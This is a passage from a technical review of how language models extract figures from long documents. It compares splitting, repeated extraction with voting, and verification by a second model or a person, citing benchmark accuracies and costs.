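The agent therefore chose the correct value in 65 of the 80 cases where it was among the candidates, or 81%. Another 20 rows would have been wrong whatever the agent chose, because the correct value was not among the candidates. About half of the rows in the SLIDERS table were also surplus, mainly because the agent had not recognised different names for the same company. Such rows can distort any answer that counts companies or adds up their debt.

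Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that FinQ100 favours systems like SLIDERS. They wrote the questions to test whether a table built for one question could answer related ones. The benchmark also has only 25 questions, so each is worth four percentage points. Still, SLIDERS leads the next system by more than 26 points, a gap that is hard to attribute to a few lucky answers.

### When splitting lowers accuracy

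The same study contains strong evidence against splitting as a general remedy. The next table compares the systems on FinanceBench and two other tests, Loong and Oolong, whose documents fit in the models' context windows. Each Loong question draws on about 11 documents, such as financial reports or research papers. In Oolong, a model must classify many entries in a synthetic document and combine the results, for example by counting them.

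| System | Model | FinanceBench | Loong | Oolong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | GPT-4.1 | 82.00% | 76.74% | 45.56% |
| Single reading | Qwen3.5 | 84.67% | 74.78% | 24.89% |
| SLIDERS | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 89.67% | 78.57% | 64.67% |
| SLIDERS | Qwen3.5 | 82.10% | 75.70% | 68.00% |
| DocETL | GPT-4.1 | 63.33% | 75.03% | 49.00% |
| Chain of Agents | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 71.30% | 54.46% | 17.11% |
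| Recursive model | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 72.00% | 60.13% | 52.00% |
| Recursive model | GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 75.33% | 72.64% | 51.42% |

DocETL extracts fields from each chunk and then combines the results. Chain of Agents passes a running summary from one chunk to the next. A recursive language model keeps the document outside its prompt, writes code to search it and can call a model on smaller pieces. On FinanceBench, all three scored between 7 and 19 points lower than a single reading by GPT-4.1.

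The type of question explains much of this. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) gives an example from FinanceBench that asks for the packaging company Amcor's net accounts receivable at the end of fiscal 2020, which is in the balance sheet. A model that can read the whole filing gains little from receiving it in pieces, and every summary or merge can lose the figure or its label. In Oolong, the answer depends on many entries, and a model can easily miss some in a single reading. SLIDERS gained 19 points on Oolong with the GPT-4.1 models and 43 with Qwen3.5.

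How a system combines its results also seems to matter, but comparing SLIDERS with DocETL does not isolate the cause. DocETL used the same fields as SLIDERS, chunks of 16,000 tokens and a stronger model for extraction, yet it scored 26 points lower on FinanceBench. Reconciliation alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because in a separate validation test on FinanceBench, SLIDERS scored 80.0% with reconciliation and 76.7% without it. Those percentages would be consistent with a set of only 30 questions and a difference of one answer. The headings attached to each chunk, the relevance gate and the way the SLIDERS team set up DocETL could all have contributed.

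*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) also reports that recursive processing could lower strong models' scores. On a task that required finding one phrase in irrelevant text, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 were right every time when they read the text directly. With recursive calls, their scores fell to 85% and 90%, respectively. Kimi K2's score on Oolong also fell, from 86.6% to 60.0%. Each result comes from a single run of 20 questions.

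DeepSeek's score on Oolong rose from zero to 42.1% with splitting, but this is weak evidence that splitting helped it understand the text. In notes on an early run, Wang attributes the zero to formatting, because the model had found the answers but written long explanations instead of the required short form.

In one case, adding a second level of calls caused DeepSeek to invent an answer. Asked for "magic numbers" hidden in the text, it answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics that it had learned in training. The second level also raised the average time for this task from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

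When recursive systems do help, most of the benefit may come from searching the document with code. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compared a recursive system with one that used code but made no recursive calls. On inputs of at least 131,000 tokens, the recursive calls added cost but little accuracy.

### Repeated searches for financial questions

In FinAgent-RAG, a system for questions about company reports, splitting the request helps less than searching again when something is missing. Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, describe a loop with up to three rounds:

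1. Split the question into sub-queries, each marked as a search or a calculation.
2. Retrieve the five best passages for each search.
3. Reason through the answer or write a short Python program to calculate it.
4. Check whether the evidence is complete and consistent.
5. If it is not, rewrite the sub-queries and search for passages not yet found.

The splitting prompt covers common patterns. It splits a growth rate into two searches and a calculation, and a ratio into separate searches for its numerator and denominator.

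One task was to calculate how much a company's provision for income taxes had changed from 2018 to 2019. In the first round, the model took the 2019 figure, $142 million, from the income statement, but took the 2018 figure, $128 million, from a note that used a different accounting treatment. This gave an increase of 10.9%. The check flagged the mismatch, so the task in the second round was to find the 2018 figure in the income statement. That figure was $135 million, which gave the correct increase of 5.2%.

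Using DeepSeek-V3, the full system answered 76.81% of 1,147 questions correctly. Shu and colleagues then removed or limited individual parts:

| Change to the system | Accuracy | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting of the question | 75.73% | 1.08 |
| No check of the answer | 75.18% | 1.63 |
| Standard search model instead of one trained on financial text | 73.82% | 2.99 |
| Written reasoning instead of Python | 73.14% | 3.67 |
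| One round instead of three | 71.47% | 5.34 |

Splitting the question made a difference of about 12 answers, which could be chance. Repeated searching helped more, but almost all the gain came from the second and third rounds. A fourth round added 0.12 points, and a fifth brought no improvement.

The loop did not reduce errors in combining figures from different tables. A simpler baseline system made 76 such errors and the full system made 77, although total errors fell by half. In one case, the system had to calculate the Asia-Pacific region's share of revenue. It found the regional revenue of $1,283 million but divided it by $4,892 million, a total from a nearby paragraph that was calculated on a different basis. The correct total, on another page, was $4,731 million. The system answered 26.2% instead of 27.1%, and its check accepted the answer because both totals were plausible.

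The full system cost $0.024 and took 15.4 seconds per question, compared with $0.003 and 2.3 seconds for a single call to the model. Sending simple questions through a shorter process reduced the cost to $0.014 and accuracy to 75.47%.

### Trial papers by treatment, subgroup and endpoint

A system can split extraction from trial papers by the details that models most often match to the wrong number. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, use separate agents to identify the treatments, the subgroups and the endpoints, which are the outcomes a trial measures. Another agent standardises the names and creates an empty table with a row for each combination. Because the rows are set in advance, a subgroup doesn't disappear just because the model omits it.

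An extraction agent then fills the table. For each cell, it receives only the passages, tables and figures indexed under the matching treatment, subgroup and endpoint. It rereads the source to correct its first answers and labels each result by how well the repeated extractions agree.

The researchers tested the system on 30 cancer trials. An entry counted as correct only if the estimate and both ends of its confidence interval matched the paper. The system got 690 of 804 entries right, or 85.8%. It flags doubtful entries for people to review, and if reviewers corrected every error among the flagged entries, 783 would be right.

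It is not clear how much of this accuracy comes from the splitting. The test on 30 trials had no single-reading baseline, and Ren and colleagues did not remove individual agents to measure their effects. They did, however, compare the two approaches on one lung cancer trial, IPSOS. In a single reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55.6% of the overall survival values right. In one subgroup, it swapped the median survival times of the treatment and control groups, 8.4 and 10.2 months. The system with separate agents, using the same model, got all the values in the comparison right. But this comparison was one run on one paper, which the researchers chose to show how single readings fail.

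Across the 30 trials, the agents used about 110 million tokens, or 3.7 million per trial. They used nearly 30% of these tokens to identify the treatments, subgroups and endpoints.

### How long a document should be before it is split

Some developers split a document only when it exceeds a certain length. The system in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026), which handles company documents such as operating procedures, extracts everything in one call if the document has fewer than 50,000 tokens. A single call makes it easier to remove duplicates and follow cross-references. The system splits longer documents into up to 16 overlapping chunks and merges the results in pairs, so 16 chunks require 31 calls (16 extractions and 15 merges). The paper justifies the threshold by cost and coherence but doesn't measure whether it gives the best accuracy.

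SLIDERS costs an average of $0.63 and takes two to three minutes per FinanceBench question. That is slow for one lookup, but later questions can reuse the table. Once the FinQ100 table exists, an answer takes about 25 seconds.

Newer models still have trouble with long extraction tasks. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, July 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. These documents differ in more than length, because the longer ones include synthetic lists with thousands of similar records. General-purpose models often stopped before the end of long lists, even when they could read the individual values.

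Coding agents, which can use programs to work through a document in steps, remained more accurate but cost more. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 93.6% overall at 27.8 cents per page, while LlamaExtract, a specialised extraction service, scored 95.6% at 8.1 cents. An average annual report of 138 pages would therefore cost about $38 with Codex and $11 with LlamaExtract. The researchers work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, and the results do not show how much of its accuracy comes from splitting.

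These comparisons used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it is unclear how much splitting would help the best current models. Zhu and colleagues tested those two models with the separate steps of NumTrace, but did not compare the results with those from a single reading.

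## Repeating the extraction and voting on each result

A language model picks its words partly at random, so repeating an extraction can recover values missing from an earlier answer, and a vote among the answers can remove occasional errors. Most of the gain comes from the first repeat or two, because a model often misses the same hard values and picks the same wrong row every time.

### How EVE works

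Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, describe a system called EVE, short for extraction, validation and enumeration. It handles one document at a time:

1. Extract. The model answers several separate queries. Each asks for the complete list of items but suggests a different way to look for them.
2. Combine. A program merges the lists and keeps every item that appears in at least one of them.
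3. Validate. The model answers several yes-or-no questions about each candidate, such as whether it is a valid answer given the document.
4. Vote. The program keeps a candidate if at least half of the answers are yes. Different names for the same item become one entry.
5. Write. The model describes each surviving item in a separate call, and the program joins the descriptions into a report.

Suppose EVE had to extract the Brandt Tools figures. One query might leave out earnings per share, and another might give the 2024 revenue of 45,110 as the figure for 2025. The combined list would contain the earnings per share, the correct 2025 revenue and the wrong one. The model would then check each candidate against the table in the validation step, and 45,110 should lose the vote as revenue for 2025. The report covers only the candidates that pass. But the model still has the whole document in its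 prompt when it writes the report, so it could add a the description a figure that was never put to a vote.

### What independent repeats would achieve

Suppose each query finds a given item with probability p. It misses the item with probability 1 − p, and if the queries are independent, m of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. This gives

recall after m queries = 1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.6, four queries find 1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974 of the items. Chen and Fleming report the correct result but give the formula as 1 − 0.6⁴, which equals 0.870.

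For the vote, let q be the probability that one validation answer is right. With an odd number of votes, n, the majority is wrong when at most (n − 1)/2 of the answers are right:

error = sum of C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k), for k from 0 to (n − 1)/2

Here k is the number of right answers, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n answers are right. For three votes, the error is (1 − q)³ + 3q(1 − q)². If each answer is right 80% of the time, that comes to 10.4%, about half the 20% error of a single answer. Five votes reduce it to 5.8%. If each answer is right only 40% of the time, voting raises the error from 60% with one vote to 65% with three and 68% with five.

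An even number of votes can end in a tie. With four votes, Chen and Fleming's example counts half of the ties as correct, which gives an accuracy of 89.6%, the same as with three votes. (They use q = 0.8 in the calculation but 0.7 in the text, which would give 78.4%.) But the algorithm keeps every candidate that ties. With q = 0.8, a correct candidate survives 97.3% of the time and a wrong one 18.1% of the time, only slightly less than the 20% with a single question. With four votes, this rule therefore keeps recall high but barely improves precision.

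Chen and Fleming also prove that the error of a majority vote shrinks exponentially as votes are added, provided the votes are independent and each is right more than half the time. Their bound is too loose to be useful for only a few votes. For four votes at q = 0.8, it guarantees only that the error is below 97%.

### What EVE gained on 100 patents

Chen and Fleming tested EVE on the names of parts rather than on numbers. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Max listed the sensors and actuators (parts that move or switch something) in 100 patents, as the first step of a safety analysis. All four are older than the models in NumTrace. The table gives the four models' average results.

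| Queries | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One extraction query | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| Two extraction queries | 87.8% | 33.1% |
| Three extraction queries | 90.7% | 22.5% |
| Four extraction queries | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| Four extraction, one validation | 73.6% | 66.7% |
| Four extraction, two validation | 79.5% | 71.0% |
| Four extraction, three validation | 76.8% | 67.6% |
| Four extraction, four validation | 81.4% | 73.8% |

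At these rates, four extraction queries on a patent with ten such parts would return a list of roughly 54 entries that includes about nine of the parts. Chen and Fleming attribute the low precision mainly to duplicates, such as "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor" for the same part. Models usually answered no when asked out of context whether two names mean the same thing. They did better when the question referred to the document.

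The abstract reports relative gains over a single extraction query of up to 24% in recall, 29% in precision and 31% in the F1 score, which combines the two. In percentage points, recall rose by 15.8, precision by 16.5 and F1 by 17.2. The paper also cites a peak recall of about 92% and a precision of 73.8%, which come from different versions of the system. The unchecked list had the 92% recall but a precision of 17%, and validation lowered recall by almost 11 points.

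Qwen benefited more than Gemini. With four queries of each kind, Qwen's recall rose from 60.7% to 88.0% and its precision from 48.2% to 77.4%. Gemini's recall rose from 70.0% to 80.2%, but its precision fell from 73.9% to 71.7%.

Two queries of each kind gave an average recall of 79.6% and a precision of 77.9%. Using four of each raised recall by less than two points and lowered precision by four points. Chen and Fleming recommend two or three of each.

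### Why the gains level off

If the extraction queries were independent, recall would have kept rising.

| Extraction queries | Recall predicted from 65.6% | Recall found |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Three | 95.9% | 90.7% |
| Four | 98.6% | 92.1% |

After four queries, the models had missed 7.9% of the parts instead of the predicted 1.4%. One reason is that some items are hard for every query to find. For example, a report might have 100 values, of which 90 each turn up in 72% of tries and ten never turn up, perhaps because the conversion to text lost their labels. One try finds about 65 values. The formula predicts 98 or 99 after four tries, but the real total is 89, and further tries can add only one more.

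Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same effect in 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. The average across problems fell much more slowly, because a few problems had a tiny chance of success on any attempt. For example, if the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, four attempts leave 20% of the problems unsolved, whereas the formula applied to the average chance of 50% predicts 6%.

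Hard items cannot explain the whole pattern in EVE, because they should also have lowered the second query's result, which almost matched the prediction. The queries have the model look for parts in different ways, for example by name or by tracing a control loop. The second query therefore probably found parts that the first tended to miss, leaving mostly hard ones.

The validation votes also did worse than independent votes would have. A single validation query kept about 80% of the correct parts in the combined list. Independent votes at that rate, under EVE's rule for ties, would have left recall at about 88% with two queries, 82% with three and 90% with four. Actual recall was 80%, 77% and 81%. The dip at three queries fits the rule, since a candidate needs one yes vote out of two but two out of three.

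This comparison is rough because EVE's validation queries are not all votes on the same question. Some check whether an item is a real sensor, while others group names or look for missing parts. In a test with one query of each kind, validation raised recall from 65.6% to 73.8%. Removing items cannot raise recall, so the validation step must have added some parts or changed how they were matched to the answer key.

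Errors shared between votes limit voting even when each vote is fairly accurate. If every pair of votes has a correlation of γ (0 for unrelated votes, 1 for identical ones), the average of n votes has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)γ)/n, where σ² is the variance of one vote. For independent votes, the variance is σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal, as *Odds Law* (2026) does, gives

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

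With a correlation of 0.5 between votes, five votes are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more votes can never raise that above two. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

The formula describes how much the votes scatter, but it doesn't show whether they centre on the right answer. Suppose a model reads three-quarters of a report's values correctly 95% of the time, and the rest, which have a close rival in the next column, only 35% of the time. Its average accuracy is 80%. If errors were independent across all values, a vote of five would raise this to 94%. In fact, the vote gets almost all the easy values right but only 24% of the hard ones, and overall accuracy rises to just 81%. (The hard values would do better if the wrong answers were scattered over many figures, because the right one could then win with less than half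 the votes.)

### Repeated mistakes in practice

Researchers usually call a vote among repeated answers from one model "self-consistency". Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested it on long documents with eight models of the GPT-4o generation. Each model answered eight times, and a vote or a judging model chose the final answer. Only 3 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset improved by more than chance could explain. They attribute this to position bias, a model's tendency to rely too heavily on certain parts of its prompt. A model that overlooks page 90 in one answer is likely to overlook that page in the others.

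Newer models make fewer mistakes but can repeat the same ones each time. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 scored 97.4% on 77 questions from a law-school admission test, both with a single answer and with a vote among five, because it gave the same wrong answers each time. On another 1,037 questions, voting corrected only 18 of its answers. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that voting among 20 answers improved Gemini 2.5 models' results by under 2%, at about 20 times the cost. Neither paper tested extraction.

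Strong agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied questions on which the most common answer was wrong. On multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1's tendency to choose particular wrong options was enough to reproduce 81% to 93% of the agreement among its answers. For five open models, this tendency explained practically all of the agreement. If a model tends to give a particular wrong answer to a question, more samples mostly repeat that answer.

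### Repeated extraction of scientific figures

In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) provide the best evidence on numbers. They gave seven recent models 18 papers on how strongly calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. For each result, the models had to extract two binding constants and five experimental details, such as the temperature and the form of the protein. Each model read each paper five times in separate conversations.

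Of the extracted details, 76.4% were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five and 19.2% varied. Voting could therefore correct errors only in the details that varied.

| Model | Worst to best run | Average run | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1–96.7% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.2–93.4% | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.4–92.7% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0–93.8% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
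| Qwen3.7-Plus | 79.9–91.9% | 87.8% | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78.4–95.2% | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 75.5–93.0% | 85.6% | 87.9% |

On average, the majority answer was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 89.0% for a single run. If the runs had the same error rate but their errors were independent, the majority would have been right 98.9% of the time. Kimi K2.6, one of the two least consistent models, gained the most from voting, while Gemini gained nothing. Kimi's best run was more accurate than its majority answer, but a user without an answer key could not have identified that run.

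The models extracted the constants more reliably than the details that give them meaning. They identified the form of the protein correctly in only 80.7% of cases. In one place, Romanov and colleagues give about 99% for the constants, but in another they give averages of 97% for the three leading models and 93% for the others. The higher figure may leave out results that a model failed to find. Either way, when a model got the experimental conditions wrong, it usually still had the right constant, so the error was a misattributed number.

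Repeated runs also help show which answers need checking. In a separate test, the models judged whether papers on lab-grown brain tissue reported certain details. When all five runs of a model agreed, the answer matched two human reviewers' answer 93.2% of the time. It matched 65.0% of the time when the runs split 4–1 and 55.2% when they split 3–2, which is little better than chance. Votes from five different models did better than votes from five runs of one model (93.3% against 89.2%), although different models can also share errors.

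For some physical measurements, a second extraction usually changes the result little. In *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, Yuan and Ramanathan (2026) had models extract curves that show which kinds of dark matter an experiment has ruled out. When they ran Claude Fable 5 twice with the same settings, the factor by which its curves were off changed by about 0.5% on a typical paper, but by at least 26% on 7 of 92 papers. The two largest changes came from different choices of physical scenario and scaling rather than poor curve tracing.

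### Keeping only the values that recur

EVE keeps an item that appears in only one list if it passes validation. Jacobson, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization*, instead discard values that rarely recur. Their method, iterative consensus scoring, runs the same extraction ten times and counts how often each data point appears. It drops points that appear once or twice, sends those that appear three to five times to a person, and normally accepts the rest.

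The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to look for measurements of helium bubbles in irradiated tungsten. Each data point combined a temperature, a radiation dose and a bubble size, so repeated runs had to agree on which figures belonged together. The system kept 14 data points from five of the 64 papers. People checked the results and found them correct.

Fourteen correct results are too few to show that the method is reliable, because a true error rate of almost one in five could still produce a perfect score by luck. The method could also easily discard good data, since only four of the 14 points appeared in all ten runs and one appeared in just three. A correct point that each run finds 30% of the time has a 38% chance of appearing fewer than three times and being dropped. Keeping every point that appeared in any of the ten runs would miss it only 3% of the time, but would also keep every error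 that appeared even once.

Jacobson and colleagues do not report how many correct points the method dropped from the real papers. They also tested the system on short papers about invented metals, running it four times and keeping only the results that all four runs agreed on. It extracted everything correctly, but they give no results for the same test without the scoring, so the repeats may not have been necessary.

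In the system of Ren and colleagues, repeated reads are not independent, because the model starts each reread from its previous answers. This lets it correct those answers but may also make it more likely to accept them. The system flags values that change between rounds, usually no more than 10% of all values, for a person to check. It also flags values from blurred figures or from papers with several versions, even when all the rounds agree, because every round could make the same mistake.

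### Following up each item separately

In *Efficient and Verified Extraction of the Research Data Using LLM*, Serdiukov, Dragvelis and colleagues (2025) tested repeated prompting on genetic probes, which are short DNA sequences that laboratories use to detect matching DNA. The sequences are made of letters rather than numbers, but a single wrong letter makes a sequence useless, much as a wrong digit does with a number.

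Their pipeline prompts the model to list every sequence in an article. For each sequence, it then opens a new conversation, supplies the whole article and poses a fixed series of narrow questions about the sequence's role and experimental conditions. This kind of prompting made the output more faithful to the article, but it took longer and gave more variable results. The follow-up questions were the slowest part.

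The number of rounds had no significant effect on the rate of hallucinated sequences. Serdiukov and colleagues conclude that a system can keep asking until the model returns an empty list, but their test was small and may have missed a modest increase. Repetition also did not remove two common kinds of error. In every round, all the models had trouble with sequences in lower-case letters and with shorthand for repeated blocks.

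Changing the input often helped more than asking again. Converting PDFs to text that preserved their tables improved reliability the most. With no task-specific prompt, most models found about half of the 20 probes in each round. With a structured prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek found all of them in the real articles.

The final pipeline extracted about 1,500 sequences, but only 208 passed all its automatic checks. The researchers estimate that matching damaged sequences back to the article could raise the share correctly extracted to about 82%. They describe most rejected sequences as nonsense, but in their benchmark most wrong sequences were close copies of real ones, which makes correcting them this way seem more plausible.

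### Counting the calls for 50 values

Suppose an analyst wants 50 values from one annual report. EVE's algorithm, as written, makes one call for each extraction query and one for each validation question about each candidate. The table omits the final writing step.

| Method | Extraction calls | Validation calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request for all 50 values | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten repeats, keeping values that recur | 10 | 0 | 10 |
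| Five repeats of a separate request for each value | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| EVE with two queries of each kind, 50 candidates | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| EVE with four queries of each kind, 50 candidates | 4 | 200 | 204 |
| EVE with four queries of each kind, 272 candidates | 4 | 1,088 | 1,092 |

The last row applies the rates from the patent test, in which four extraction queries found 92.1% of the items but only 16.9% of the list was correct. Figures might produce fewer surplus candidates, because a program can recognise that 48,620 thousand dollars and $48.6 million are the same amount, though it would still have to work out whether "revenue" and "net sales" refer to the same measure. EVE also writes a separate description of each surviving item, which adds at most 50 more calls if all the survivors are correct.

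The length of each prompt matters as much as the number of calls. An average annual report is 126,274 tokens long, so 204 calls that each include the whole report would process about 26 million tokens. If each validation call instead received a 1,000-token passage, the total would fall to about 0.7 million, and roughly 70% of that would come from the four extraction queries, which would still include the whole report. The passage would still need its column headings, units and footnotes. Asking about all 50 values in one validation call would also save money, but a single misreading of the table could then affect many answers.

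## Checking extracted values with a second model or a person

A second check on extracted values is most useful for showing a person which ones to check. Models that reread their own answers correct few wrong values, and models that are asked to judge figures often reject correct ones. When two models extract a value separately and disagree, at least one is probably wrong, but roughly one in twenty of the answers they agree on is also wrong.

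### What the checker sees

Suppose a model extracts 45,110 as Brandt Tools' revenue for 2025, when that is really the 2024 figure. Four arrangements could catch the mistake.

| Arrangement | What the checker sees | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The same model rereads its answer | the report and 45,110 | the model rewrites its answer |
| A separate model judges the answer | 45,110 and the report or the cited page | the system drops the value, corrects it or extracts it again |
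| Two models extract independently | only the report and the request | the system flags the disagreement, or the models see each other's answers |
| A person reviews flagged values | the competing values and the passages they came from | the person corrects the value |

The rereading model and the judge both start from a figure in the right row of the right table, so they have to detect that the column is wrong. A second extractor finds the value without being given the first answer, 45,110. If it returns 48,620, a simple program can detect the conflict but cannot determine which value is right.

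### When a model rereads its own answer

In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026), Oami, Okada and colleagues tested self-review on 36 papers about sepsis. In mid-2024, they had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro extract 504 background items, such as study designs and patient characteristics, and 208 outcome values, such as the number of deaths.

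The researchers compared three prompts. The first was a plain request. The second put "Let's think step by step" before the request, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The third followed the request with an instruction to find problems in the answer and improve it, which they call self-reflection. They ran each prompt in three sessions, and two people compared the answers with data extracted by hand.

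| | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background items without errors, plain request | 81.6% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| – with chain of thought | 82.2% | 91.0% | 89.2% |
| – with self-reflection | 85.0% | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Errors in 208 outcome values, plain request | 77 | 31 | 143 |
| – with chain of thought | 80 | 38 | 136 |
| – with self-reflection | 91 | 47 | 80 |

The background rows are averages over the three sessions, and the outcome rows come from the first session. Self-reflection improved the background results by only 1.1 to 3.4 points. Scoring for these items was lenient, since an answer counted as error-free if about 80% of its information was right.

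For the outcome values, the effect of self-reflection depended on the model. Gemini's average accuracy over the three sessions rose from 27.8% to 63.0%, but in the first session GPT-4o and Claude both made more errors after rereading than with the plain request.

Most of these changes were in missing values. Gemini left out 136 outcome values with the plain request and 73 with self-reflection, while GPT-4o and Claude each left out 15 more with self-reflection. Self-reflection did almost nothing to reduce errors in the values the models did extract. Across the three models, incorrect values, including those from the wrong time point or treatment group, stayed at 17, and invented values fell from five to four.

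Some of the differences may be due to chance, because only 45% to 66% of each model's outcome answers were consistent across sessions. Self-reflection also took 1.7 to 2.7 times as long as the plain request. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, self-review likewise left precision almost unchanged. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may be better at finding their own mistakes.

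### A separate model as judge

A separate judge is not checking its own answer, but it can flag too many correct figures as errors. Panda designed FinVerBench to measure how well models detect existing errors in financial statements. The test uses the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large US companies. Panda made copies with one figure changed, usually by 0.5% to 20%.

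The main comparison covered 43 unaltered sets of statements and 62 altered ones. Each model received a checklist of accounting relationships, such as subtotals and the items that make them up, and had to decide whether the statements were consistent.

| Model | Altered statements flagged | Unaltered statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
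| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

Seven of the 14 models flagged every set of statements, so their perfect detection rate doesn't show that they can identify errors. Claude Sonnet 4 did far better than two newer Claude models, which suggests a team should test the exact model and prompt it plans to use.

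Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that in 39 of them the model's arithmetic was correct. The test statements leave out many lines of the real accounts, and the model treated them as complete. For Cisco, it added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The difference was other current assets that the shortened statement omitted.

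The checklist may have encouraged this mistake by presenting simplified sums as rules. Panda wrote another prompt that warns models about missing lines but did not use it to compare the models. The false-alarm rates therefore come from one prompt, and a better one might reduce them considerably.

Some of the altered figures behind Claude's perfect score had telltale decimals, such as $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded them, Claude's detection rate fell to 79.0%, still with no false alarms. Because only 43 sets were unaltered, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

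When most values are correct, even a judge with a modest false-alarm rate can flag more correct values than wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 extracted values are wrong, a judge with Qwen's rates would flag 47 of the wrong values and 707 of the correct ones. A judge with a 79% detection rate and an 8% false-alarm rate would flag about 40 wrong values and 76 correct ones.

Checking a single extracted value should be easier than checking whole accounts, because the judge can compare the value with its source. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for papers on prostate cancer trials. The system fills in 133 fields per paper and gives a verifier each value with the page cited for it. The verifier must work out its own answer from the page before comparing it with the extracted value. This order is meant to keep the verifier from accepting a number just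 because it appears on the page.

Even so, the verifier's rejections were often wrong. In one version, the system dropped every value that the verifier could not reproduce, and 53% of the dropped values were correct. The verifier's negative readings corrected 0.26% of all fields but introduced errors in 0.34%, partly because it sometimes missed a value that was present.

In the final version, a value that the verifier cannot reproduce can stay in the table with a warning. Another agent considers the objection, and a person can check the field later. The verifier's objections then corrected 0.38% of fields and introduced errors into 0.34%, so the verifier was only slightly more useful as a source of warnings than as a filter.

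### Sending rejected values back

After a rejection, a system can also give the extractor the judge's reason and have it extract the value again. For the Brandt Tools error, the new prompt might explain that 45,110 is in the column for 2024.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCAT*, use such a loop to collect data on chemical reactions from engineering papers. Their system works in four steps:

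1. An agent copies passages that may contain the requested values, without interpreting them.
2. It fills in the fields from these passages and their surroundings.
3. A reviewing agent marks each section of the results as a pass, a minor fix (for formatting) or a major error.
4. After a major error, the system repeats the extraction with the reason for the rejection in the prompt.

The loop is meant to prevent errors like one Grok-3 made when extracting data from a paper on its own. The paper gave the density of acid sites on a catalyst as 131 micromoles per gram, but Grok-3 assigned this figure to molecules that form during the reaction.

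The reviewing agent judged 4,398 sections from 733 papers. It passed 82.0%, requested minor fixes in 15.3% and found major errors in 2.7%, or about 119 sections. The reviewing agent can miss the same misattributed number as the extractor, so these verdicts don't measure accuracy. Three chemical engineers also scored the results for 20 papers. They generally rated accuracy highly, but their scores for completeness varied more.

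*AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates whole meta-analyses. Its validation agent is instructed to look for each extracted statistic in the relevant results section, table or caption, allowing for rounding. The agent corrects a wrong value if it can find the right one elsewhere in the article, and removes any value it cannot verify. This should work better against invented numbers than against misattributed ones, because misattributed numbers do appear in the article.

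The main test was a meta-analysis of whether messages written by language models persuade people better than other messages. The pooled effect was 0.143 standard deviations in AutoSynthesis's analysis, compared with 0.020 in the human one. Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of studies. But the effects for the seven results in both analyses had a correlation of only 0.69, so the analyses also differed on individual results.

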